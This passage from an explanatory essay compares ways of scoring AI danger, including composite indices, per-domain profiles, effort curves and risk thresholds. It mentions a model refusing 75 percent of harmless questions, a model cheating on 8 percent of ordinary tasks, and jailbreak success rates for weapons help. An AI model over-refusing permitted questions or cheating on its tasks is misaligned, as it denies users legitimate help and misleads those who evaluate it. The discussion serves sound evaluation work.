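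Developers also tend to game published targets. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes the best result will get a higher score even if the versions' scores differ only by luck.

A company would want its model to get a low danger score, and the simplest way to achieve that is to make the model refuse more. The DeHarm-Score doesn't account for the harmless questions that the model then refuses too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar scores, 0.90 and 0.95, but Sonnet refused 75 percent of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, while Haiku refused only 9 percent. *SciHazard* reports those refusals separately, so readers who look only at the main score will miss them.

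MLCommons keeps many of AILuminate's prompts confidential, along with the way it combines its graders, so that nobody can aim for a perfect score. This secrecy makes the benchmark harder to game, but it also makes grading mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Defenders of composite scores can fairly reply that separate scores are no safer from gaming, because a company would find it easier to train for one published threshold than for an average of many hidden tests.

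### Profiles, curves and thresholds

The simplest alternative is a profile, which lists the results for each domain without combining them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, works this way. Its report on Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, gives eight results. For example, attempts to get help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards 5.7 percent of the time, attempts to get help with biological weapons did so 6.2 percent of the time, and the model cheated in 8.0 percent of runs on ordinary tasks.

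A profile of models A and B would make the difference between them obvious, and nobody would have to choose weights. Concrete results can also be easier for the public to grasp than an index, because they don't require explaining a scale. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to an average of 50 percent.

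Individual entries still depend on the attacker's effort. Gray Swan's 5.7 percent success rate is for one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once 69 percent of the time.

Profiles can also become hard to use. *ForesightSafety Bench* divides risk into 20 areas and 94 narrower dimensions, so a company can advertise the flattering results and a journalist can pick the most alarming. Tong and colleagues set out to avoid crude summaries, but they still publish an overall ranking of 18 models alongside the detailed results, which suggests that readers want a summary.

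Concordia offers a compromise by giving each model two scores, one for capability and one for safety. It plots these against each other and marks the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. This avoids having to decide how to weigh capability against safety, but it can mark many models without ranking them, and each score is still a composite.

The curve over token budgets that McFadyen and colleagues recommend shows how much effort a result took, but it costs much more to produce than a single score. Testing ten models in three domains at four budgets, with five runs each, would need 600 runs. A ranking would also hide cases where two curves cross, so that one model is more dangerous in the hands of a stalker with an ordinary subscription and the other in the hands of an intelligence service.

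Laboratories have mostly set separate thresholds for different risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and describes thresholds at which a specific capability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of seven areas, a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk.

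Separate thresholds for each domain can also give a clear trigger, which counters the argument that only a composite can. If the limit for each domain were 50, model B would exceed it in the third domain and model A would not exceed it in any. Both models would pass a limit of 50 on the average. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to each threat scenario, with separate scenarios for attackers of high and low skill. This requires no common unit, since nobody has to compare one scenario with another.

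In practice, many thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave them between 8 and 34 percent. The reviewers found many commitments too imprecise for anyone to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had complied. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies instead of models, urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Both reviews use the kind of composite score that critics distrust, but they also publish the detail behind it.

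The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have all published frontier AI frameworks, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that cyber thresholds can be difficult to set and evaluate. The ability to find flaws also helps the people who repair them, so a threshold based on capability alone may restrict defenders as well as attackers.

More thresholds mean more false alarms. If a company runs ten independent tests and each has a 5 percent chance of crossing its limit by error, there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The company can repeat any test that crosses its limit, but this takes time just before a release, when pressure to explain the result away is greatest.

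Thresholds can also miss a model that falls just short of each one. A model that scores 49 in all three domains would stay under a limit of 50 in each, but an attacker might combine its abilities to work out who runs an anonymous account, find that person's home from a photograph, and then break into their computer. Separate limits would not catch this risk unless someone also tested the whole chain as a single task.
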